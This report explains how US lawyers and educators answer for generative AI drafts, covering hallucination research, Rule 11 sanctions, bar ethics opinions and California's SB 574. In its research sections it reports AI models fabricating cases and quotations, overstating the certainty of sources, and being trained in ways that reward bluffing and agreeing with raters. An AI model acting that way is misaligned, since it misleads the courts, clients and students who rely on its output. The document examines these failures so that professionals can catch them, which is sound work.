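# Professional responsibility rules for lawyers and educators who supervise generative AI output

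## What lawyers and educators answer for when AI drafts

Generative AI is software that produces text or other content on request. Lawyers use it to draft briefs, contracts and letters of advice. Educators use it to draft teaching materials, feedback on student work and reports about students. In both professions, the person who signs the text or sends it out is responsible for its contents and can rarely shift the blame to the software. The rules that impose this responsibility differ considerably between the two professions. Lawyers in the United States must follow state conduct rules, adapted from the American Bar Association's Model Rules, and the rules of each court where they appear. Educators are bound by a mix of licensing codes, employment contracts and institutional policies.

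In an early case, Mata v. Avianca (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Guidance from the bar followed, including the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which Humiston (2024) recommended to Minnesota lawyers in *Ethics guidance for generative AI use*. By February 2026, the errors had changed. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that they now often involve false quotations and wrong statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases.

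### Why a fluent statement can be false

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to generate answers without having to look them up. Some products add a search step that retrieves real documents, but the model may still describe them incorrectly. With or without search, the model can produce a hallucination, which is output that reads plausibly but has no basis in fact or in the source it names.

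Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate its training text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, and prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting. A model can sort well and so makes few mistakes where facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, but birthdays follow none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if all its training text was accurate. A case citation is much more like a birthday than a spelling, because the parties' names don't predict the volume and page.

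Later training should remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one in ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and zero by answering "I don't know". They compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam.

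*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this account alongside two others. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The other is that training on human approval rewards agreement, because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them. That should worry a lawyer who asks for authority (a decision, statute or other legal source) to support a client's position, because the request invites agreement.

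None of this quite explains why a model that has the real source in front of it still overstates what the source says. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports to rewrite. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and across the tasks most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report named a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in the medical texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Explicit instructions to preserve meaning and certainty helped, but about 40% of the scientific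 rewrites were still altered. The cause is unsettled, but Belem and colleagues suggest that models may have absorbed the habits of confident genres such as science journalism, or that training on human preferences favours decisive prose. They tested no legal or school documents, so the rates may not carry over.

Summaries show a similar drift. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten older models with the original texts. They looked for changes from a specific group to a whole category, from past tense to present, and from a finding to a recommendation. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion of this sort compared with expert summaries of the same medical articles. Asking the models for accuracy did not fix the problem, and it made broad conclusions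 somewhat more common in summaries of abstracts. The first two changes are dangerous in legal work because they can turn one decision into a general rule, as when "the court held this landlord liable" becomes "landlords are liable".

Readers may also fail to notice when AI degrades the facts in a text. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that people judged text more polished and more credible after it had passed repeatedly between AI systems, even though its factual information had degraded.

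### How a lawyer answers for a draft

A sanction is a penalty that a court imposes in a case before it. American federal trial courts impose sanctions mainly under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes a lawyer who signs a filing vouch for its legal and factual basis after reasonable inquiry. The opposing party can move for sanctions after giving the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. The judge can also start the process by ordering the lawyer to explain. According to the rule's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a sanction must go no further than deterrence requires. It may be a non-monetary order, a penalty payable to the court or, if the opposing party moved for sanctions, some or all of the legal fees that the violation cost that party. Appeals courts have their own powers. In the Fletcher case, Elrod ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500, relying on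 Rule 46(c) of the appellate rules, which covers "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar", and on the court's inherent power to punish abuse of its process.

Discipline is action against a lawyer's licence or standing, and it usually begins when someone, such as a client, an opponent or a judge, files a complaint. *The Disciplinary System in Minnesota*, from the Minnesota Office of Lawyers Professional Responsibility, describes one state's process. Volunteers on district committees, some of them not lawyers, carry out the first investigation of most complaints. The office then decides whether clear and convincing evidence shows a breach of the conduct rules. Isolated, minor misconduct leads to a private admonition or private probation, while the state supreme court can reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer for serious misconduct, which includes false statements to a court. The court disciplines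 30 to 40 lawyers a year, and another 100 to 120 receive admonitions. The office often dismisses complaints about matters still pending in court unless the misconduct is clear or the judge has referred it, so discipline during a case depends largely on whether the judge noticed the misconduct.

The Minnesota office cannot sue a lawyer for careless work or recover a client's money. To seek damages, the client must bring a negligence claim, often called malpractice, and generally prove that the lawyer fell below the standard of reasonable care and that this failure caused a loss. The same conduct can lead to both a malpractice suit and a discipline complaint. In a Minnesota Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw and unrelated to AI, clients won a malpractice suit and their new attorney also reported the conduct to the discipline office.

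Sanctions and client losses do not always occur together. If an opponent spots an invented case and the judge disregards it, the client may have no loss that damages would compensate, but the lawyer still faces a sanction. No judge sees a private letter of advice, so an overstated sentence in it will probably draw no complaint unless the client acts on it, loses money and finds out why.

### How an educator answers for a draft

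Educators have no single equivalent of the bar. In most American states, a public agency or standards board licenses schoolteachers under a code of conduct and can reprimand them or suspend or revoke their licences. Complaints come from employers, parents or other members of the public. University teachers generally hold no such licence, so their employer is the main authority over them. School districts and universities can warn, retrain or dismiss teachers, within the limits of the contract and any union agreement or tenure.

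An institution's academic integrity policy sets rules for honest work, including what AI help students may use. It also governs the staff who enforce those rules by specifying who may accuse a student, on what evidence, and who decides the case. The instructor usually starts the case, but the student receives any penalty, which can range from a lower mark to expulsion.

A student's remedy is an appeal, which can overturn a finding or restore a grade. When internal appeals run out, some students go to court or, in some countries, to an outside ombudsman. A successful appeal corrects the record, but the teacher whose report was wrong may face no consequences. Students also have little equivalent to a client's negligence claim, because American courts have largely refused to hear suits for "educational malpractice".

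### Five levels of error

A hypothetical example shows how far an AI draft can stray. A court holds, on the facts of the case, that a landlord who ignored three written complaints is liable for a tenant's injury. A lawyer represents another tenant, who complained once and whose landlord had begun repairs. The lawyer asks an AI for a paragraph on the decision, then twice asks it to make the paragraph stronger.

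| Level of error | Wording of the draft | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading omission: a true account that leaves out something the reader needs | "The court held the landlord liable, on the facts, after three ignored written complaints." The draft is silent about a later ruling that refused to extend liability to a landlord who had begun repairs. | Reading the surrounding law |
| Overstated conclusion: a claim with some support in its source, but broader or more certain than the source allows | "Landlords are liable when they ignore a written complaint." | Reading the decision |
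| Misstated authority: a real source cited for something it does not say or decide | "The court held that a landlord is liable whether or not the tenant complained." | Reading the decision |
| False quotation: words in quotation marks that do not appear in the real source | "In the court's words, 'the duty to repair does not depend on notice.'" | A text search of the decision |
| Fabricated authority: a cited source that does not exist | "The appeal court confirmed this rule two years later", with a case name and citation that belong to no decision | A database lookup |

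Errors nearer the top of the table take much more work to check. A clerk can look up a citation in seconds and search for a quotation in a minute or so. Comparing a holding with its description takes a reader who understands both, and finding the missing later ruling takes research that nothing in the draft prompts. Misstatement, overstatement and misleading omission together make up subtle distortion, which can't be caught just by confirming that the source exists. Nor can a false quotation, but a mechanical search exposes it.

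Real filings contain the same mixture. The Fifth Circuit's order in the Fletcher case listed 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misrepresentations of law or fact. Elrod recounts that one of the five was a claim that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award, when it had affirmed one.

The levels sometimes overlap. *Gaps or Hallucinations* (2024), a taxonomy of errors in AI legal analysis, draws on an earlier distinction between correctness (whether a statement is right) and groundedness (whether it rests on valid references). The overstated sentence about landlords might be correct because another case supports it, but still lack proper support in the case cited. Case records can blur the levels further. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, codes the errors in Mata v. Avianca as fabricated, false quotes or misrepresented, and "misrepresented" can cover both a reversed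 holding and an exaggerated one.

Overstatement is also a matter of degree. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two versions of a sentence expressed more certainty, agreement was weak, about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A judge or an appeal panel asked to punish an overstatement has to decide how much is too much, and careful readers would disagree about that.

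*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who asked Claude to correct fabricated quotations that a law clerk had caught in a first draft, then filed the new version without reviewing it. Seven quotations in the filing were missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them, and the judge imposed a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course.

Asking a second model to compare the draft with its source is more sensible, but that model can miss a change in meaning when the surrounding text has also been reworded. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change of strength or precision, such as "often" to "always", in each of 80 passages and asked four models whether the passage still meant the same. Wrongful approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points when another model had reworded the surrounding prose, even though the altered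 sentence was identical. One model approved a passage while noting a "minor" shift from "often" to "always". A short checklist covering certainty, frequency and scope cut wrongful approvals by 24 to 76 points. These figures are a poor guide to how often such a check would fail in a law office, because the errors were planted in general prose and most of the rewrites Kaliutau reviewed may have shifted some other claim too.

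The same error can happen in schools. Suppose a teacher runs an essay through an AI detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and the report says "likely AI-generated". The teacher then writes to the academic integrity office that the student did use AI. The report supports the accusation, but the letter states an estimate as fact, and a panel that sees only the letter can't tell that the finding was uncertain. Here the teacher wrote the overstated conclusion, but an AI asked to turn the report into a formal letter could do so just as easily. Comparing the letter with the report would catch the error. If the letter also left out dated drafts that the student had supplied, only someone who read the whole file would know.

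Rules differ in how much of this they cover. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a Florida court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule clearly covers fabricated authorities, but it is much less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a real decision described too broadly. Even a rule that clearly did so would achieve little if nobody who could seek a sanction, file a complaint or bring an appeal ever opened the decision. Which of the five levels do the rules for lawyers and educators reach on paper, and which do they reach in practice?

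## Supervision duties and the bar ethics opinions

A lawyer's formal responsibility for an AI draft rests mainly on three conduct rules that predate generative AI. Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, Rule 5.1 covers supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers supervision of everyone else who works on a client's matter. None of them lists kinds of error. Since late 2023, bar committees have tried to fill that gap with ethics opinions, which are published interpretations of the rules and are usually advisory. Ignoring an opinion is not itself an offence, but a discipline office can still charge the lawyer with breaching the underlying rule.

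### Who answers for whom

Rule 1.1 requires the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation" that the work reasonably needs. Muchman (2024), a member of the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), notes that under a comment on the rule, lawyers should also keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The duty is personal, so a sole practitioner with no staff owes it in full. It also applies to errors of any size. A lawyer who cites a decision without reading it has hardly been thorough, whether the decision does not exist or the draft only overstates what it held.

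Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers and Supervisory Lawyers*, one state's version of the second rule, requires partners and other managers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that all its lawyers follow the conduct rules. A lawyer with direct authority over a colleague must make the same efforts to ensure that the colleague follows them. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* extends both duties to the supervision of nonlawyers, such as paralegals and investigators. The conduct rules do not bind nonlawyers directly, so the supervisor has to see that their conduct is "compatible with the professional obligations of the lawyer".

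Cognella's textbook chapter *A Lawyer's Obligation to Supervise Their Subordinates* notes that the ABA leaves "reasonable efforts" undefined and recommends internal policies, for instance to detect conflicts of interest and track deadlines. A managing partner can therefore breach Rule 5.1 by leaving the firm without any policy on AI, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. One bad filing does not prove a breach if the firm had a sensible policy and trained people to follow it.

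A supervisor is responsible for someone else's breach in narrower circumstances. The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.1* and its counterpart for nonlawyers, *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022), describe two. The first covers any lawyer who orders the conduct, or who knows the specifics and ratifies it. The second covers a partner, manager or direct supervisor who learns of the conduct in time to avoid or limit the consequences but fails to take reasonable steps.

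Suppose an associate files the overstated sentence from the earlier example, "Landlords are liable when they ignore a written complaint." A partner who knew that the decision was narrower and approved the sentence anyway has ratified it. A partner who finds out the day after filing and does nothing is also responsible, because a correction could still limit the damage. Both grounds require knowledge, which a partner who never opened the decision lacks. The discipline office would then have to show that the partner's supervision was poor in general, which is harder to prove from a single exaggerated sentence. A partner may never learn of an overstatement, but soon hears about an invented case because the opponent or the judge can't find it. If the partner signed the filing, though, the court can hold the partner directly responsible under Rule 11.

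### When the assistant is a program

Rule 5.3 developed around the supervision of secretaries and paralegals and was first broadened to cover outsourcing. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*, the ABA's Formal Opinion 08-451 of August 2008 allowed lawyers to send legal and support work to people outside the firm, provided the lawyers remained ultimately responsible, as if those people belonged to their own firm. In 2012 the ABA amended the comments on Rules 1.1 and 5.3 to address outsourcing and changed "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance" in the title of Rule 5.3. The new comments gave examples of outside help, including a company that manages documents for a lawsuit and an internet-based service that stores client information. Florida's *Rule 4-5.3* still has "Assistants" in its title.

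Many lawyers now read "assistance" in the title of Rule 5.3 as covering software. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* treats it as settled that the rule requires lawyers to supervise AI tools as nonlawyer assistants. The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) recommends treating an AI tool as a "virtual assistant" and its work like that of a subordinate. The rule's text supports this reading less than its title does. The operative paragraphs still refer to a nonlawyer and to "the person's conduct", and the 2012 amendments were about outside contractors. Muchman's account of Opinion 512 fits the text better. In that account, supervisors must make sure that the firm's lawyers and staff use AI properly, and the guidance on outsourcing helps them deal with the vendor. The output itself then falls under the lawyer's own duty of competence.

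Both readings require the lawyer to check the draft, but they lead to different habits. A lawyer who thinks of the software as a junior colleague will tend to supervise it like one, and several of the usual ways of supervising a junior colleague work badly with software.

A partner can instruct a paralegal never to describe a decision in stronger terms than the court used, and can expect the paralegal to comply. Tests by Belem and colleagues showed that the same instruction has less effect in a prompt to a generative AI model.

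Training a person means correcting mistakes and relying on the person to remember the corrections. A law firm usually can't do this with a commercial model, and a correction in one conversation may not carry over to the next. The firm can instead write standing instructions or buy a different product. Most of the training Muchman describes is for people, and it covers how to use the tools, the ethical issues they raise and how to handle confidential data.

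Accountability is the part of supervising people that carries over least well to software. A paralegal who makes up a quotation may be fired and can be asked where it came from, but a program has no job to lose, and the lawyer would have to check any explanation it generated. Under a comment on Rule 5.3 published by North Dakota Courts, supervisors should allow for the fact that nonlawyers lack legal training and are not subject to professional discipline. By that reasoning, software needs closer supervision than a paralegal, even if its answers show a wider knowledge of case law.

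The rule that makes a supervisor responsible for an assistant's breach is also hard to apply to software, because it depends on whether the assistant's conduct would break the rules if a lawyer had done it. Rule 3.3, on candor, forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement to a court, and there is no settled way to decide what a program knows. The lawyer's own conduct is easier to judge. In the landlord example, the lawyer twice asked for a stronger paragraph, and a human assistant might have objected that the decision would not support it.

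Opinion 08-451 adds checks on the vendor. As Muchman summarises the ABA's advice, these include references, credentials, conflicts of interest and whether the firm could sue if the vendor broke the agreement. Such checks can protect a client's secrets and money, but they do very little to help a lawyer judge whether the next summary will be right.

### The sliding scale in Opinion 512

The ABA committee warned in Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024, that a lawyer who relies on AI output without an "appropriate degree" of independent checking could breach Rule 1.1. The committee did not fix that degree, which depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to do less checking with a tool built for legal practice or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, particularly if the lawyer's past experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

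In one example from the opinion, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer first tests the tool on a subset by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries. If the summaries prove accurate, the lawyer may not have to read the rest.

The committee's warnings went well beyond invented cases. It said that uncritical reliance on AI output can lead to inaccurate advice to clients and "misleading representations" to courts and third parties. A representation can mislead even when its sources are genuine. In its discussion of candor, which Muchman quotes, the committee listed problems that had already arisen: "nonexistent opinions, inaccurate analysis of authority, and use of misleading arguments". Before filing anything, lawyers must review the output, including its analysis and citations, and correct misstatements of law and fact, misleading arguments and any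 failure to include controlling authority, meaning decisions that bind the court.

Fabricated authority and misstated authority are clearly on that list. "Misleading arguments" is broad enough to cover an overstated conclusion. Missing controlling authority is one form of misleading omission, so in the landlord example, the later ruling that refused to extend liability would count if it came from a court whose decisions bind the judge. The committee did not list false quotations separately, but a quotation that appears nowhere in the decision is a misstatement of fact. Opinion 512 therefore covers all five levels of error, at least in court filings. Its weak point is the amount of checking it accepts outside them.

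### What fifty clean contracts prove

The contract example contains no numbers, so suppose a lawyer has 1,000 contracts, picks 50 at random, compares each with its summary and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the summaries is wrong, the chance of picking 50 correct ones is about (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.058. At 95% confidence, a perfect result on 50 contracts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, or about 60 wrong summaries in 1,000. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing three by the size of the error-free sample.

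The 6% is an upper limit, and the true error rate may be far lower. But a sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it may seem. If 2% of the summaries were wrong, a lawyer who checked 50 would still find no errors more than a third of the time. A single error among the 50 would raise the upper limit to about 9%. To lower it to 1% in a very large collection, the lawyer would need to check the summaries of about 300 contracts and find no errors.

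The calculation depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail in ordinary practice. The first is that the sample is random, but a busy lawyer may pick the shortest contracts or those at the top of the folder. The second is that the tool stays the same between the test and the real work, but the vendor may update the model. The third is that the checker catches every wrong summary. If the checker catches only half of them, the ceiling roughly doubles, to about 12%.

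The last assumption is the most doubtful for subtle distortions. A summary that names the wrong tenant is easy to catch, but one that says "the tenant may end the lease after a year" looks right until the reader reaches the contract's condition, "if the landlord agrees". Random samples can also miss rare clauses. If only one contract in 50 lets the other side walk away when the client's company is sold, a random sample of 50 has more than a one in three chance of containing no such contract. The test would then not measure how the tool handles the clause that the client may care about most.

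### Trust, but how much?

In Opinion 267 (November 2024), the Mississippi Bar committee adopted the ABA's passage on verification word for word, including the contract example, and added that the proper approach is "trust but verify".

National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (May 2026) directly attacks this advice. It first objects to starting from trust in tools whose main professional risk is "plausible falsehood", and argues that lawyers should treat output as unverified until they have confirmed it. It concedes that this distinction might seem to make no difference, since the Mississippi committee still requires verification.

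The more serious objection is to treating past experience with a tool as a reason to check its output less. Vendors change models, interfaces and safeguards, so a tool that worked last week may behave differently today. The ABA committee itself called AI tools "a rapidly moving target" and cited a Stanford study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research products. A *National Law Review* article describes a hypothetical lawyer who has used a legal research tool for some time, has never seen it invent a case, and so checks less and files a fake citation. The article also criticizes the ABA's contract example for leaving out the stakes of the matter, the cost of a missed provision and whether the sample was representative.

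The example of the imagined lawyer who files an unchecked citation is not quite fair to the ABA, because the section on candor in Opinion 512 separately requires lawyers to review citations and analysis before submitting anything to a court. The criticism is stronger against Mississippi, whose committee copied the sliding scale but not the section on candor, because it had been asked only about confidentiality, verification, fees and disclosure to clients. The criticism also holds for advice letters, contracts and negotiations, which don't go before a court.

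Experience is also an unreliable guide because lawyers remember only the errors that came to light, and those are mostly the conspicuous ones. A lawyer who has "never seen it invent a case" has learned something about fabricated authority but almost nothing about overstatement, because an overstated summary seems correct unless someone compares it with the decision. Years of apparently trouble-free use could therefore reassure a lawyer who was missing subtle errors every week.

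The Mississippi committee gave a practical argument for a standard that varies with risk. If lawyers must repeat all the work by other methods, it wrote, "there is no point in using those tools in the first place". Clients also pay for the time spent checking. A lawyer with ten hours for review will probably protect the client better by spending eight of them on the twenty contracts that matter most than by spreading the time evenly over a thousand. Reading everything doesn't guarantee that every error is caught, since tired people miss things too. Lawyers already accept sampling when software sorts documents for disclosure in a lawsuit.

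*National Law Review* also ends up letting lawyers verify "according to risk." It would allow testing on a subset to support a first pass, if the test was recent and used the same tool and the same kind of documents. The disagreement is about what evidence justifies less checking. Opinion 512 leaves room for lawyers to rely on a measured error rate on the documents in hand, which is decent evidence within the limits of the sample, or on a general feeling that the product is reliable, which is poor evidence. There is little reason to check only a sample of the legal authorities cited in support of advice, because there are usually few of them and each one matters.

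### How the other bars compare

Internet for Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers' Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) lists guidance from 17 American jurisdictions. Florida and New Jersey issued theirs in January 2024, a few months before the ABA, and Texas followed in early 2025. The Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations wrote a joint opinion. The table compares these four documents with the ABA and Mississippi opinions. Its entries for the four are based mainly on summaries, and the full documents may name more than the table shows.

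| Guidance | Checking required | Errors named |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | An "appropriate degree", depending on tool and task; review of analysis and citations before filing | Fabricated authority, misstated authority, misleading arguments, missing controlling authority |
| Mississippi Opinion 267 | "Trust but verify", on the ABA's scale | Fabricated authority; "misinterpretations" in general |
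| Florida Opinion 24-1 | Verify the accuracy of the work | Convincing but inaccurate answers; no level singled out |
| New Jersey preliminary guidelines | Verify citations | Fabricated authority, with Mata v. Avianca as the example |
| Pennsylvania and Philadelphia Joint Opinion 2024-200 | Verify "all citations and legal analysis" | Errors of analysis as well as citation; no level singled out |
| Texas Opinion 705 | "Always verify the accuracy of any responses" | No level singled out |

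The Texas wording is much stricter than the ABA's. Taken literally, it would rule out the contract example, because the lawyer there leaves most of the summaries unread. A Texas lawyer might reply that testing a sample verifies the whole, and "verify" could be read either way. The Pennsylvania wording is the most useful of the four for catching subtle distortion, because a lawyer who has to verify the legal analysis must compare each claim with its source, which would expose misstated or exaggerated holdings.

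ABA Journal's *Lawyers should take these precautions when using artificial intelligence* reports that Florida describes the danger as "inaccurate answers that sound convincing". That description covers both overstated conclusions and invented cases, but a lawyer who has read about the sanctions in Mata v. Avianca will naturally think of invented cases. The Mississippi committee's wording is similarly unclear. It requires lawyers to verify the "accuracy and sufficiency" of AI work but never explains "sufficiency", though a summary that omits a later ruling is surely insufficient.

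Other bar opinions differ in emphasis. According to Internet for Lawyers, Alaska's opinion ties verification to hallucinations, while Oregon's compares the tool to a nonlawyer assistant that the lawyer must supervise. New Mexico's forbids lawyers to submit unverified output to a court. The District of Columbia committee warned in April 2024 that AI products "are not search engines" and can draw only on the data used to train them. That warning was sound for early chatbots but does not fit products that search for real documents before they answer.

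Some of this vagueness is deliberate. According to The Daily Record (2024), the New York City Bar's ethics committee presented its Opinion 2024-5 as a chart of general guidelines because lawyers in a developing area "need guardrails and not hard-and-fast restrictions". A long list of known errors would go out of date quickly, but general guidelines give little help to someone deciding what to do with a particular draft. A bar committee could add a short checklist like the one in Kaliutau's experiment with very little effort, though lawyers might gain less from it than the models did.

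The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, published advice on generative AI in January 2024 that is similar to guidance in the United States. It warns of hallucinations and asks barristers to verify the software's output and to keep exercising their own professional judgement.

### New York's 2026 guidelines and AI that acts

The most substantial recent document is the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association's House of Delegates approved on 31 October 2026. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) describes it as guidance on how existing duties apply, with no amendment to the state's conduct rules. Katz's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (2026) quotes the association's stated aims, which include keeping "legal decisions in human hands"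 and reducing bias.

The document runs to 96 pages, and the guidelines fill about eleven of them. Guideline 3A covers diligence and the verification of AI-assisted work in less than a page. Guideline 8A covers candor, accuracy and court submissions. The association put the two subjects in separate guidelines, so the verification guideline also applies when a lawyer uses AI for private advice and no court is involved. The commentary is longer, with about nine pages on candor and twelve on supervision.

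Five guidelines deal with supervision. Guideline 9A is for firms and their managers, 9B for lawyers who directly supervise other lawyers, and 9C for subordinate lawyers, who have responsibilities of their own. Guideline 9D covers "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems," so software falls under the same guideline as paralegals and outside contractors. Guideline 9E covers agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with limited human supervision) and other systems with authority to act.

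Of the five levels, only fabrication has a glossary entry, under the single term "Hallucination / Fabrication". No guideline title or glossary entry mentions false quotation, misstatement, overstatement or omission. The word "Accuracy" in the title of Guideline 8A is broad enough to cover all of them, much like the general wording in Florida and Texas. The Fifth Circuit had described the shift from fake cases to misdescribed real ones eight months earlier, so a separate glossary entry for misdescribed cases would have been useful.

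Like most of the opinions, the guidelines also cover confidentiality and fees. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that lawyers may not charge clients for the hours AI saved.

Agentic AI has become the main reason for new guidance. The State Bar of California updated its Practical Guidance in 2026 after the state's supreme court asked it to consider the subject. Internet for Lawyers summarises the update as prohibiting the delegation of legal judgement and requiring manual review of any AI-generated filing or decision. That is stricter than the ABA's scale, though "manual review" could mean anything from a skim to a comparison with every source. California's bar has also proposed changes to the comments on its conduct rules. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reported that a New York City Bar committee wants to go further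 and add a national framework for AI to the Model Rules.

Florida's bar is considering a second opinion, which Robert (2026) describes in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. Under the draft, AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. In the draft's example, an agent that a lawyer has given broad access and the job of managing a calendar could assign other agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, contact the people invited and write agendas. The draft also says lawyers should tell clients when those clients are communicating with a program. The bar's review committee on ethics was due to vote in the second week of December 2026, with a final vote by the board of governors likely in the spring.

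The Mississippi committee had also named advice and negotiation, but objected only to "relying solely" on AI for them. Florida's "never" is easier to apply, but it leaves open the many tasks between managing a calendar and taking a deposition, and some of those can send an overstated sentence to someone the lawyer never meant to address. For example, an agent might summarise a meeting and email the summary to everyone who attended, with "the client may settle" changed to "the client will settle". The other side may read that sentence before the lawyer does, and the supervisor can then only try to correct it. The methods of checking in Opinion 512 and its state counterparts are mostly meant for drafts that a lawyer reviews before they are sent.

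## Court rules and statutes written for AI use by lawyers

Bar opinions interpret duties that lawyers already had. Since 2023, individual judges, several court systems and the California legislature have also written AI-specific rules, and a lawyer who breaks one can be sanctioned or disciplined for that alone. Most of the drafters were reacting to invented cases, so their wording covers fabricated authority well. Whether the rules also cover subtler problems often depends on a single word, such as "verified" or "accurately".

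### California's Senate Bill 574

The California legislature passed Senate Bill 574 in August 2026 without a vote against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026). The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces, creates two duties to check AI work, and different bodies enforce them.

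The first duty is in the state's licensing law for lawyers. A lawyer who uses generative AI must take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of its output, including all case and statutory citations, and to correct "any erroneous or hallucinated output" in any material the lawyer uses. That material includes advice letters and contracts, where Opinion 512 was weakest. The same section forbids lawyers to enter confidential information into systems that outsiders can access or to delegate the practice of law to AI, though it does not define delegation.

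Because this duty is part of licensing law, the State Bar would normally enforce it through discipline. The State Bar of California's *Board Recommends NextGen Uniform Bar Exam* (2026) projects more than 24,000 incoming complaints for the 2026 fiscal year, while staff numbers fall. The bar's discipline office, already stretched, is unlikely to spend much time on an exaggerated sentence in a private letter.

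Courts enforce the second duty. The bill amends section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, California's counterpart to Rule 11, so that no paper filed in court may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". The ban applies regardless of the citation's source. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, whom Carolino quotes, point out that it also covers citations from an associate, a paralegal, a research service or an old brief.

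A lawyer violates the California ban by filing a citation without checking it, even if the citation is correct, though in practice nobody will find out about the violation in that case. Under Rule 11, a partner who files a fake case can argue that relying on a trusted colleague was a reasonable inquiry. Under the California ban, that argument fails unless the colleague was also an attorney responsible for the filing and checked the citation.

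The amended section also has gaps. It excludes discovery motions (disputes over what evidence each side must hand over), although those motions cite cases too. The citation ban refers only to attorneys, so it doesn't bind people who represent themselves. A lawyer can also avoid sanctions under this section by withdrawing or correcting the paper within 21 days, even when the judge raises the problem. Federal Rule 11 gives that grace period only when the opposing party asks for sanctions. California judges still have other powers to punish bad filings.

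Before imposing a sanction, the court must consider whether the party asking for it "has exercised due diligence". This gives opponents a reason to read the cited decisions themselves, which may help catch subtle errors.

### What happened to "read and verified"

The January 2026 draft was stricter and banned citations that the responsible attorney had not "personally read and verified". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026), that phrase came from *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), in which a California appeals court fined a lawyer over fabricated quotations. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) listed an agreed amendment under which the lawyer filing a document would certify that they, or an attorney under their supervision, had personally read every case cited.

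The final bill removed both requirements by deleting "read and" and replacing "the attorney" with "an attorney", a change that Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) calls slight. The signed law includes the words "personally verified" but no certificate of reading. CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the successive versions without their strike-through formatting, so deleted words appear beside the new ones.

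The change makes little difference for catching fake cases, which a database lookup exposes without any reading, but it could matter a great deal for catching subtle distortion. In the landlord example, a brief states that "landlords are liable when they ignore a written complaint" and cites a real decision with the correct volume and page. Looking up the case verifies the citation in the narrow sense, but the lawyer would have to read the decision to learn that the tenant complained three times and that the court confined its ruling to the facts.

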